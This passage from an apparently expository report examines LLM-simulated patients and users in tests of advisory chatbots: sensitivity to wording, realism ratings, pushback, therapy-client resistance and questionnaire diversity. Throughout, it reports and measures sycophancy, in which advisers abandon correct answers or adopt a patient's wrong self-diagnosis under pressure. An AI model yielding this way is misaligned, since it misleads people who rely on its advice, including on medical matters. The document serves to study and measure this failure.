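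With the original wording, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the average physician (90.5%). When the patient's language became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost at most 3.6 points under any change, but it started with the lowest accuracy.

Some of that loss could reflect real changes to the cases, because a more dramatic message can make the illness sound worse. To check, the researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all the changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o then lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while the physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' result is weak evidence that doctors ignore tone, since the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians were steady. The models' losses are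 more informative, because the models changed their advice on cases where the physicians' majority decision did not change.

GPT-4o wrote the altered messages, so the experiments show how models respond to a model's imitation of an anxious or expressive patient. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier collection of the same kind, quotes the instruction for one type of rewrite, which is to add uncertain language so that the patient sounds "more unsure". Real anxious people may hedge about different things, perhaps including the decisive symptom.

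The five models are also old now. Newer models had little trouble with everyday wording when they answered Fraile Navarro and colleagues' triage cases with a single letter, but that experiment did not add strong emotion or heavy hedging. Wording can also cause problems outside medicine, since the adviser in the shopping tasks was less successful with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

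### Asking people to spot the simulated patient

Many developers test a simulator's style by showing transcripts to people and asking which ones came from a machine. This is a version of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation.

In the study of 44 simulated patients, the judges were 50 psychology undergraduates, 47 of whom are included in the published counts. Each saw 20 pieces of dialogue, half with replies from the doctors playing patients and half with GPT-4o's replies to the same clinician. Half of the students received a hint that a computer's replies tend to be more formal and structured, avoid fillers and repeated words, and sometimes run longer.

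| Students' judgments | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated replies correctly identified | 74 of 230 (32.2%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |
| Human replies correctly identified | 179 of 230 (77.8%) | 203 of 240 (84.6%) |
| All replies judged human | 335 of 460 (72.8%) | 319 of 480 (66.5%) |
| All judgments correct | 55.0% | 68.1% |

Without the hint, students identified only 32.2% of simulated replies, which is worse than chance, mostly because they answered "human" 72.8% of the time. If they had ignored the text and answered "human" at that same rate, they would have identified 27.2%. They could therefore tell the difference slightly, and they were right 55% of the time overall. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues interpret the worse-than-chance result as meeting the classical standard for passing the Turing test, but it mostly reflects the students' general preference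 for answering "human".

The hint, a few sentences of advice, raised detection of simulated replies by almost 20 points, so the replies had stylistic traces that most students hadn't known to look for. Passing such a test therefore depends on the judges as well as the simulator. Clinicians who have heard thousands of patients, or the same students after an hour's practice, might have done much better. The human replies came from doctors, so even if nobody could tell the two apart, the test would have shown only that GPT-4o resembles a doctor playing a patient.

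Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, used a much better human comparison. They analysed 2,053 conversations between real patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately handles the medical content, the patient's emotional state, the conversational strategy and the communication style. Fifteen human graders tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time.

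In the same study, researchers gave the simulator five distinct personae and tested how well four language models judged the urgency of each case. Across 1,164 cases that clinicians graded, communication style could significantly alter the triage result. This is stronger evidence than the rewritten messages provide, because the simulator's design drew on how real users write. But the patients in the triage test were simulated, so it can't establish how often real people with each style receive the wrong advice.

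### Clinicians' ratings of realism

Clinicians' ratings are more relevant than students' guesses, but they are hard to interpret. For *GPAgentBench-2K*, two senior physicians audited 32 dialogues, judged 93.8% of the simulated patient's turns plausible and largely agreed with each other. In *Think Like a Doctor*, physicians rating the realism of simulated patients barely agreed, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so little agreement, their average rating is weak evidence of how realistic the patients were.

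Some ratings measure how closely the speaker follows a script. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* describes an experiment in which 20 medical students questioned a simulator called AIPatient and trained volunteers with no medical background, using a text interface that hid which was which. The students rated AIPatient higher for keeping to the case script, at 4.32 on average compared with 4.08 for the volunteers. The study counts this as higher fidelity, which makes sense for teaching. But the volunteers' lapses may have been ordinary forgetfulness and improvisation, which a realistic simulated layperson should also show.

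The audit in the study of 44 simulated patients has the same limitation, because the clinical educators checked replies against the script, and a patient who recited it without error would have scored 100%. Two educators checked 1,094 turns and found that 96.6% were accurate and appropriate, while 2.8% contained invented or false information. In one error, the simulated patient said both parents had had a heart attack, but in the script only the mother had.

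### What a realism test can catch

Realism tests are still worth running because they are quick and cheap compared with a trial involving hundreds of people, and they catch obvious faults. Physicians reviewing the simulated patients in *Think Like a Doctor* noticed some who volunteered their own diagnosis, which would ruin a test of diagnostic skill. The Malay experts noticed patients who listed every symptom in one sentence. Developers can fix such faults before paying for human participants. A simulator whose patients readers immediately recognise as simulated probably shouldn't be used for testing.

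Passing as a person is much weaker evidence, because a reader sees one transcript at a time. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), for example, clinicians interviewed a simulated psychiatric patient. Of the six who rated it, one found it slightly realistic, four moderately and one very. None reported a factual inconsistency. Yet across the 16 interviews, the patient described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others. Each answer was believable by itself, so only someone who compared the sessions could have noticed the contradiction.

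A missing type of patient is even harder to notice. Suppose that graders see equal numbers of real and simulated transcripts, and that the simulator perfectly imitates 90% of real users. The other 10%, who answer in two or three words, have no simulated counterpart. A grader who somehow knew this could be certain that the terse transcripts were real, and would do best by calling all the others simulated. That grader would be right about every simulated transcript and a tenth of the real ones:

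Best possible accuracy = ½ × 100% + ½ × 10% = 55%

Matos and colleagues' graders also reached 55%, but that score couldn't have ruled out this fault in the simulator. Graders who don't know which users the simulator leaves out would have no reason to treat a terse transcript as a clue, so they would do little better than guess. Nothing suggests that the simulator has this fault, and Matos and colleagues designed it to cover varied styles.

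The adviser's score could be wrong by several points. If the adviser gave correct advice to 90% of the users the simulator imitates and to 40% of the terse users, who make up 10% of the total, its accuracy with real people would be 85%. Its score in the simulated test would be 90%, and a developer reading the transcripts would find nothing wrong with any of them.

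## How simulated clients disagree, resist and give way

A simulated patient can describe a problem convincingly and still accept advice too easily. Tests need realistic *pushback* (disagreement, doubt or resistance from the user) because some advisers abandon a correct answer when the user objects. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Kinds of pushback

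The mildest kind of pressure is doubt. A user who asks "are you sure?" adds no information, so the adviser has no good reason to change a correct answer. A user who keeps repeating a false belief, for example that a chest pain must be a pulled muscle, applies more pressure and gives the adviser a wrong answer to agree with.

Minimising symptoms is harder to score because it can seem to change the facts of the case. If a patient says the pain "isn't that bad", advising less urgent care may be reasonable. Relatives can minimise symptoms too, as they did in some of the ChatGPT Health scenarios.

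Some people evade or withdraw instead of arguing. Someone asked about their drinking may change the subject or answer in one word, and someone who is fed up may close the app. Chen found that simulated customers resist too little, and calls their failure to walk away the "disengagement deficit".

Therapists use the word *resistance* more narrowly. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as avoiding or limiting disclosure that the counsellor has asked for, because disclosing would cause discomfort or anxiety. That definition covers evasion, but a patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis may be hiding nothing. A simulated client that resists realistically in therapy may therefore be a poor test of whether a medical adviser gives in to a patient's false belief.

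### How often real users push back

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of real and simulated pushback. From WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, Huang took conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user held. A simulator read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages without being told which were real.

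The main comparison covered 1,777 conversations, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the simulator. Another model judged whether the chatbot's position was correct.

| What the chatbot did | Real users who pushed back | Luna's simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
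| Endorsed the user's position | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed a correct position | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect position | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users pushed back two and a half times as often when the chatbot disagreed with them as when it agreed. For Luna, disagreement made no difference overall. Huang expresses this as a *stance gap*:

Stance gap = (simulated rate after a challenge − simulated rate after an endorsement) − (real rate after a challenge − real rate after an endorsement)

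For Luna, the gap is (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points. A simulator that pushed back ten percentage points more often than people do in both situations would have a gap of zero. The gap therefore measures whether simulated users respond to disagreement as people do, regardless of how argumentative they are overall.

Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. Huang used a language model to review 20 conversations in which Luna objected to the chatbot agreeing with the user. In 10 of them, Luna corrected the user's own claim, which none of the real users did.

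This could make tests of medical advice misleading. If an adviser wrongly says that two drugs are safe together, a simulated patient with a model's medical knowledge may object and prompt a correction. Most laypeople would have no reason to object, so the error would go uncorrected.

Luna also replied that the chatbot had misunderstood ("I meant...") after 21.2% of challenges, compared with 5.7% for real users. A closer reading of 40 such replies suggested that about half insisted on the same point in different words. Counting those as pushback would shrink the stance gap to between 5 and 8 points.

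Other simulators behaved differently. In a smaller comparison of about 200 conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. It responded to disagreement much as people did but argued about twice as often. Claude Haiku 4.5 argued less than people, pushing back after 13.5% of challenges and 7.1% of endorsements. Most of the models Huang tested were therefore not too agreeable, contrary to the common complaint about simulated users.

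The human rates are less certain than they look. Huang selected unusually explicit challenges, and in a random sample of 50 challenges only 8–10% of real users pushed back. The model that labelled the messages also tends to miss disagreement, finding only about 45% of it on a separate public dataset. One alternative judge put Luna's stance gap near zero. The conversations covered many topics, so the rates for medical or legal advice could be quite different.

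Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which is closer to the subject of advice, analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its Claude models what to do in their own lives. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in 15% on average in other areas. Those other areas include health and wellness, which made up 27% of all the conversations. These rates are per conversation and Huang's are per message, so they can't be compared directly.

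Users in publicly logged health chats have little opportunity to push back. Paruchuri and colleagues' labels for these chats include rejection of the chatbot's answer, but more than half of the conversations ended after one message. Some of those users may have disagreed and left. No known study has compared how often laypeople and simulated patients dispute the same medical advice.

### Why simulated clients give way early

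Studies of simulated therapy clients usually find that they cooperate too much. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern called "counselor-following", in which a client resists for a few turns and then goes along with whatever the counsellor suggests. The counsellor then appears to have made progress and scores higher, even if it has only been fluent and sympathetic.

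The training on people's ratings that encourages oversharing is a likely cause here too. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) links it to a bias towards agreeableness and complying with requests, and a counsellor's suggestion is a kind of request. The conversation itself probably adds to the effect, because after several turns of patient, supportive counselling, a model will tend to portray the client as getting better.

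*PSI-Bench* shows how quickly this happens in simulated depression. The researchers ran seven models in two simulator designs. Patient-Ψ uses diagrams of a client's beliefs, and Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into written rules of behaviour. They built the simulated clients from profiles of people in human conversations about depression, then compared the simulated and human conversations over up to 16 turns.

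A language model labelled each client message by stage. In the *problem* stage, clients keep telling the same story with little reflection. In *transition*, they start to examine their thoughts and feelings, and in *change*, they show a new understanding or a clear emotional shift. A separate label covered filler such as greetings.

Over 40% of the human clients stayed in the problem stage throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated clients left it at around turn 3. The simulated clients' mood started out overwhelmingly negative and became much more positive by the fourth turn. Between 30% and 50% of the human clients were emotionally neutral at any given turn, and their share of positive messages rose slightly before falling again.

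Message length may explain part of the rapid progress. The human clients averaged 18 words per message, while the simulators averaged between 64 and 319. A client who writes 200 words has room to describe the problem, reflect on it and propose a solution in one message.

The human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted, because privacy rules make real therapy transcripts hard to obtain. Volunteers asked to discuss depression may have stayed on the problem because that was their task. They also talked to other people, while the simulated clients talked to a language model playing the therapist. The results held when the researchers replaced that model with another, but both models may have steered clients towards solutions faster than a human counsellor would. The direction of the difference is convincing, partly because the simulated clients in the German counselling study also moved to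 solutions early. The gap between turn 3 and turn 16 is less reliable as an estimate of how much real patients differ from simulated ones.

Twenty mental health professionals checked the benchmark's ranking of 14 simulators by reading pairs of simulated conversations and choosing the one in which the patient sounded more real. Their majority choice matched the ranking in 91.7% of pairs (κ = 0.82, where κ measures agreement beyond chance). The test was fairly easy, since the paired simulators were at least four places apart in the ranking. The professionals agreed with one another only moderately (κ = 0.43).

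The high kappa supports the ranking, but it doesn't validate the human conversations as a standard, because none of the pairs included one. The professionals' comments are better evidence of how simulated clients give way. They objected that these clients proposed coping strategies and rational explanations too soon, when real patients may still feel overwhelmed.

As with simulated customers, using a larger model did not reliably help. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B came closer to the human conversations than the 120B version did in both designs. The researchers suggest that more capable models produce clients who are too coherent and self-aware and sound more like therapists than patients.

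### Too eager or stuck on refusal

Counsellors who practise with simulated clients complain both that the clients resist too much and that they give way too easily. Steenstra and colleagues built SimPatient, which plays a person with an alcohol problem so that counsellors can practise motivational interviewing, a method for helping people find their own reasons to change. SimPatient tracks four psychological factors, including the client's confidence and sense of control, and updates them each time the counsellor speaks.

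Eighteen professional and student counsellors each held three sessions with a simulated client. Most found the replies sensible, but several wanted more resistance and ambivalence. One professional mentioned the "perfection of the client", and a student said that real clients relapse far more often. Another student noticed that the simulated client did not lie convincingly about what it had done between sessions.

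The simulated patients in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite problem. They followed rules from expert counsellors and were designed to resist advice. At least 88 of the 94 novice counsellors rated each patient as authentic. But one participant with experience of addiction work said that the patient seemed "in a loop" of refusing every suggestion in the nicest possible way. The participant said that "most [real] people just lie" and, after three or four questions, call the suggestion a good idea so that the counsellor will stop.

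That is one person's opinion, but it identifies a kind of pushback that doesn't show in transcripts. A client who says "I'll do that" without intending to looks the same on the page as one who is persuaded. A simulator could easily produce such replies, but scoring them is hard because a test would have to record what the client privately intends.

Simulated clients probably refuse mechanically because of how the instruction is written. A line in the prompt telling the model to resist applies at every turn, whatever the counsellor has just said. People usually resist something specific, such as a question that feels intrusive or a suggestion they have already tried, and they ease off when the counsellor responds well.

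The experiment by Louie and colleagues suggests that the way simulated patients react can affect whoever counsels them. Counsellors who practised without feedback made inappropriate suggestions 5.9 percentage points less often, but they also showed strong empathy 9.6 points less often. Louie and colleagues think the counsellors may have learned this from the patients, who reacted sceptically to suggestions and no differently when shown empathy. An AI adviser trained on conversations with such patients could learn the same habits.

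### Simulators that resist for a reason

Newer simulators are designed to make resistance depend on the conversation. Liu and colleagues trained ResistClient to do this, starting with 1,849 counselling sessions from a large collection of real Chinese conversations. They considered the clients in these conversations too compliant, because privacy editing tends to remove difficult exchanges. They had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 find moments when the counsellor touched on one of the client's vulnerabilities, then rewrite the client's reply and up to three later turns. After rewriting, 1,761 sessions contained resistance.

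The rewritten replies fall into five types of resistance (controlling, emotional, defensive, avoidant and compliant) and two types of cooperation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on these sessions. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, to make it reason before replying. The reasoning steps cover the client's history, how the client feels about what the counsellor has just said, and which type of reaction to give. The rewards came from counsellors' ratings of these steps.

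The untrained Qwen3-8B, given only a prompt describing the reactions, resisted often, but just 36.5% of its resistance matched the dataset, compared with 70.4% for ResistClient. However, the dataset's "correct" reactions were largely a language model's rewriting, so ResistClient's higher figure mainly shows that it learned its training material.

In full sessions with the same AI counsellor, clients simulated by Patient-Ψ cooperated in 87.9% of their replies, and those simulated by ResistClient in 60.8%. Expert counsellors rated ResistClient as more realistic (2.39 out of 3, compared with 1.87 for Patient-Ψ). Liu and colleagues present the lower cooperation rate as an improvement, but they had no rate for real clients to compare it with. If real clients cooperated in 75% of their replies, for example, the two simulators would be about equally far off.

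*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) makes a simulated client's resistance depend on trust. It divides the client's story into pieces and gives each a trust threshold. Early on, the client mentions trouble getting out of bed, but they hide a childhood rejection until they trust the therapist. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and changes by a quarter or half a point after each exchange.

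If the therapist approaches information the client isn't ready to share, the simulator withholds it and signals only that the subject is uncomfortable. Before each reply, the simulator chooses an emotional reaction and a behaviour. Resistance can affect how much the client says (going quiet), what they talk about (changing the subject) or how they say it (becoming defensive). Sessions with the same client can therefore go very differently depending on whether the therapist is considerate or pushy.

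Ten annotators with a background in psychology rated conversations from PatientAct and three older simulators. PatientAct scored 3.82 out of 5 for the quality of its resistance, and the best of the others scored 3.15. When Sabour and colleagues put the client's whole story back into the prompt, PatientAct's score fell to 2.78, a larger drop than when they removed the trust thresholds. This suggests that simulated clients give way partly because their prompts contain the whole story, including what they are supposed to withhold.

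A language model judging the same conversations rated a different simulator's resistance highest. It also rated a stripped-down PatientAct, with no emotional reactions or choice of behaviour, above the full version on every criterion, while the human annotators preferred the full version on every one. Developers who used only the model's ratings would have removed a feature that makes the clients more realistic to people.

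Qin and colleagues' CARS, which walked out on the dismissive therapist in the *PatientHub* comparison, bases resistance on whether the topic touches on one of the client's painful beliefs and whether the counsellor's approach confirms the client's fears. Four experts in cognitive behavioural therapy rated its resistance between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5 on average, depending on the model behind it.

A resistant client doesn't guarantee a hard test, because the counsellor can avoid provoking resistance. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 kept CARS cooperating in over 70% of turns, largely by explaining psychology and asking for information. A language-model judge scored them higher than most specialist counselling models. Qin and colleagues interpret this approach as avoidance, but it could also be sensible counselling, depending on whether real clients would have found it helpful.

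None of the three teams compared their simulator's resistance with that of real clients. PatientAct comes closest to being based on real clients, because its levels of trust and the way trust changes come from a study of 212 real counselling sessions. But the only evidence that its clients resist realistically is ratings, as with ResistClient and CARS.

*Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) describes 3,836 examples of client resistance, each with the counsellor's reply, from text sessions between clients and licensed counsellors on Chinese platforms. An automatic detector with a reported accuracy of 91.4% found the resistant messages. Running the same detector on all the messages in real and simulated sessions would give a rough estimate of the missing rate of resistance among real clients.

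### Patients who hold on to a wrong diagnosis

A model giving medical advice can become much less accurate if the simulated patient is stubborn enough. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested six models as advisers on 1,273 multiple-choice cases from US medical licensing questions. GPT-4o-mini played each patient twice. In the standard version, the patient gave a full and neutral account. In the biased version, the patient believed the most plausible wrong answer, emphasised whatever supported it, and never changed their mind. After three rounds of conversation, the adviser chose one of four answers.

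| Adviser | Standard patient | Biased patient | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better with biased patients than random guessing. When the advisers were wrong, they followed the patient's belief more often than chance would explain. With three wrong answers available, a third of errors would match that belief by chance, but the actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

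The biased patient's account still contained the relevant facts, so missing information can't explain the fall. More capable advisers' scores also fell less. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, dropped only from 87.2% to 85.1%. All of these models are old, and current ones may lose less.

The study involved no human participants, and nobody has measured how many real patients behave like the biased simulated one. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that real bias is often milder and may come and go during a conversation, so they may have overestimated its effect in routine use. Their simulated patients also used technical phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve", which could make a wrong self-diagnosis sound more authoritative than a layperson's would.

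GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy depends as much on the share of patients who are biased in this way, which the study doesn't provide, as on how far accuracy falls with those patients. If 10% were biased and the rest were like the standard patient, overall accuracy would be 67.3%; if half were biased, it would be 58.5%. Both figures use the same measurements of the same adviser, and the study offers no basis for choosing between them.

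### How the mix of users changes a sycophancy score

The same arithmetic applies to tests of sycophancy. An adviser *yields* when it agrees with a user's mistaken view, and it may do so more often under some kinds of pushback than others. For each behaviour *b*:

Measured sycophancy rate = Σ (share of users showing behaviour *b*) × (adviser's yielding rate under *b*)

The yielding rates describe the adviser. The shares describe the users, and in a simulated test they come from whoever wrote the prompts.

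In this invented example, two advisers talk to users who all start with a mistaken belief. Some users accept the reply, some object mildly and some object strongly. An adviser can give way even when the user never objects, by agreeing with the mistaken belief straight away.

| | No pushback | Mild pushback | Strong pushback | Overall yielding: easygoing mix | Overall yielding: argumentative mix |
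|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in the easygoing mix | 70% | 25% | 5% | | |
| Share of users in the argumentative mix | 40% | 35% | 25% | | |
| Adviser A's yielding rate | 5% | 20% | 50% | 11% | 21.5% |
| Adviser B's yielding rate | 10% | 15% | 25% | 12% | 15.5% |

Adviser A's sycophancy rate is 0.70 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 50% = 11% with the easygoing mix, and 0.40 × 5% + 0.35 × 20% + 0.25 × 50% = 21.5% with the argumentative mix. The rate nearly doubles although Adviser A's behaviour hasn't changed.

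The mix of simulated users can also change which adviser looks better. Adviser A is slightly less sycophantic than the other adviser with easygoing users but clearly more sycophantic with argumentative ones. A developer choosing between them would need to know which mix is closer to the real users. Publishing the yielding rate for each kind of pushback would at least let others weight the rates by their own mix.

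In real guidance conversations, Anthropic similarly found sycophantic behaviour more often when people pushed back (18%) than when they didn't (9%). If 15% of users push back, the overall rate would be about 10%. A test in which every simulated user pushed back would give a rate of 18%, if the adviser behaved the same way. Anthropic's published overall rate is 9%, so its figures don't fit together exactly. They are also correlations, and the conversations with pushback may have been harder for other reasons.

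The formula is also harder to use with real shares because the adviser influences them. In Huang's data, people pushed back far more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, so an adviser that corrects its users will face more pushback than one that flatters them. If a test counts only the answers an adviser reverses under pressure, an adviser that agrees with everyone from the start will score perfectly because it has nothing to reverse. Counting immediate agreement as yielding, as the invented example does, avoids this problem.

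Scoring must also account for whether the user is right. Huang warns that a simulated user like Luna applies pressure mainly when the adviser is wrong, so a test may reward fact-checking instead of firmness. If the scorer counts every change of answer as yielding, the adviser will lose marks for accepting a valid correction. The problem is smaller when the chatbot correctly challenges a user, which is the case that matters most for sycophancy. Luna pushed back on 21.1% of correct challenges and real users on 19.3%, so in a test limited to these, Luna would push back about as often as people do.

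## Differences between one patient and the next

A developer can test an adviser on a sensible mix of easygoing and argumentative patients and still give nearly all of them the same illness. Suppose an adviser recognises depression when people mention feeling low, but misses it in people who complain only of tiredness, poor sleep and loss of interest. The adviser will pass if every simulated patient with depression mentions feeling low. Each patient is believable, because many depressed people feel low, but the group includes none of the people whose depression the adviser would miss.

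Running more conversations doesn't make up for a lack of variety among simulated patients. A thousand conversations with nearly identical patients give a score with a small margin of error, but they are more like repeated interviews with one patient than a sample of a thousand. Clinicians who rate the realism of single transcripts can't detect this lack of variety.

*The Average Patient* (2026) has the most detailed measurements of this effect. The researchers had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as simulated patients and compared their answers with those of people in eight existing samples.

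### Different symptoms with the same score

The main questionnaire was the PHQ-9, a standard measure of depression. Respondents rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27. Clinicians call 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe and 20–27 severe.

People can reach the same total with different symptoms. In this invented example, all four answer sheets add up to 12:

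| Symptom | Person A | Person B | Simulated patient C | Simulated patient D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Low mood | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Appetite problems | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling worthless | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor concentration | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

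The researchers measured *diversity* by taking two answer sheets with the same total, finding the difference on each question, and adding up the differences:

Diversity = average of Σ |first patient's answerₖ − second patient's answerₖ|

Here k runs over the nine questions, and the average covers many pairs. In the invented example, persons A and B differ by 8 points and the two simulated patients by 2. These numbers are close to the real ones for the moderate band, where pairs of people differed by about 8.7 points on average and pairs of responses from a typical model by 1.3.

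Comparing only sheets with equal totals keeps severity out of the measurement. Otherwise, a developer could make simulated patients look varied by requesting both mild and severe cases, even if the patients within each group were all alike.

The PHQ-9 answers came from 41,714 adults in a US national health survey. Other samples covered anxiety, general distress, physical symptoms, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, trauma and eating disorders. One of these was 2,359 older adults in rural China entering a depression trial. On each questionnaire, every model answered 50 times at each of four severities, with and without a warning that such forms contain checks for exaggeration. Each model also answered 50 times as an ordinary adult with no particular condition.

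### The information budget

A simulated patient usually starts from a short description, and the researchers worked out how much variety such a description can produce. They measured variety in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Nine questions with four answers each allow 262,144 different answer sheets, or 18 bits. The *information budget* is an upper limit on how much of that variety a simulator can use:

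Variety of answer sheets ≤ information that the persona passes into the answers + randomness of each answer, added up over the questions

In symbols, H(X) ≤ I(P; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | P), where P is the persona, X is the whole answer sheet and Xₖ is the answer to question k. The first term, the information passed from the persona to the answers, can't exceed the information in the persona. A persona that names one of four severities carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A set of 400 different client descriptions carries up to log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits, enough to give each client a unique answer sheet.

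The models' answers were too predictable for randomness to supply the rest. The randomness of a single answer averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits out of a possible 2, depending on the model. Over nine questions, that allows one persona at most the equivalent of 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets, compared with a limit of about 1,300 to 12,500 for people with the same totals. These figures are approximate because they come from batches of only 50 sheets.

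The budget limits how much simulated patients can differ, but a large budget doesn't guarantee variety. When the models played 400 clients from CACTUS, a published set of counselling intake forms, only 43–68% of their PHQ-9 answer sheets were distinct, compared with 97–98% for real people with the same total scores. The answers did not reflect most of the information in the client descriptions.

### What an average patient would score

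The researchers attribute this to the model answering each question at the level typical of the condition and severity named in its prompt. It would then answer 1 to every question for mild depression, 2 for moderate, and 3 for severe.

This leads to an odd prediction for moderate depression, because nine answers of 2 add up to 18, one band above the moderate range of 10–14. A person in the moderate range averages only 1.1 to 1.6 points per question, usually because some symptoms are frequent and others are absent.

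| Severity named in the prompt | PHQ-9 band | Typical answer | Predicted total | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 2 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | Between 2 and 3 | 18–27 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 3 | 27 | 25 |

The prediction works well for moderate and severe depression but is too low for mild depression. One possible reason is that the models treat "mild depression" as a diagnosis, for which clinicians usually require a total score of at least 10. To test this, the researchers removed the label and described only mild effects on daily life. Both models tested still scored above the mild range in at least 94% of responses, so the label can't be the whole explanation.

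In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had six models simulate patients based on five published cases with known scores. Here too, the models gave almost the same answers every time but exaggerated, overstating severity by 0.7 to 1.8 points on a six-point scale. Longer conversations increased the error. The models could portray severe illness but not moderate illness, which Haase and colleagues call a "missing middle".

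### How little the models varied

In *The Average Patient*, people with the same total score varied 1.5 to 11 times more than the simulated patients across the questionnaires. The largest difference was for GPT-5.2 on the PHQ-9, and the smallest was for three models on a set of six questions about trauma.

The models also rarely left out a symptom. In questionnaires with PHQ-9 totals of 15–24, "not at all" made up 0–4.5% of the models' answers, compared with 10–15% of people's. Excluding the self-harm question, every model reported all eight remaining symptoms in at least 99% of these questionnaires, while about 50–60% of people with the same totals did so.

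The models look no more realistic on this point when compared with a clinical sample, which might be a better standard than the US survey because most people in the survey were not psychiatric patients. The Chinese trial participants, who had depression, reported all nine symptoms even less often than Americans with the same totals (2.5% against 5.0%).

Two of the questionnaires also included symptoms that the models apparently treated as unusual for the condition. On the questionnaire about physical symptoms, the models reported fainting in 21% of responses, compared with 76% for people with the same total scores. This supports the researchers' explanation, because a model giving typical answers would omit untypical symptoms. An adviser tested on such simulated patients would not encounter depressed people who sleep well or people with unexpected complaints.

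Adding enough random noise to the models' answers to match the variety of human answers made the relationships between symptoms less realistic. Among people with the same total score, for example, those with sleep problems also tend to be tired, and the models only partly reproduced such patterns even without the noise.

### People who faked an injury

Simulated patients imitate an illness they don't have, and people doing the same might give the same stereotyped answers. The researchers tested this with an existing dataset on university students. It included 69 students who had been injured, psychologically or physically, 46 uninjured students who answered honestly, and 39 uninjured students who were told to fake an injury to get a tuition discount. All completed a 20-question checklist of trauma symptoms.

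The 17 models played an injured student. In this table, each group's share of "not at all" answers appears beside the share among injured students with the same totals:

| Who answered | "Not at all" answers | Injured students with the same totals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students faking an injury | 27.9% | 31.2% | 0.90 |
| Uninjured students answering honestly | 55.4% | 56.2% | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the closest model | 3.2% | 8.6% | 0.37 |
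| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.2% | 17.2% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.00 |

The students who faked an injury resembled injured students much more closely than any model did. They knew to leave some symptoms out. A statistical classifier could distinguish 16 of the 17 models from the injured students, but it could not distinguish the students who were faking. That test is weak because it used only 14 to 24 injured students for each model, so the shares of "not at all" answers are better evidence.

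Many of the models rated their symptoms so severely that few injured students had comparable totals, so some of the ratios are uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a useful check because all its totals fell within the main range of the students who faked. It still answered "not at all" less than a fifth as often as injured students with the same totals.

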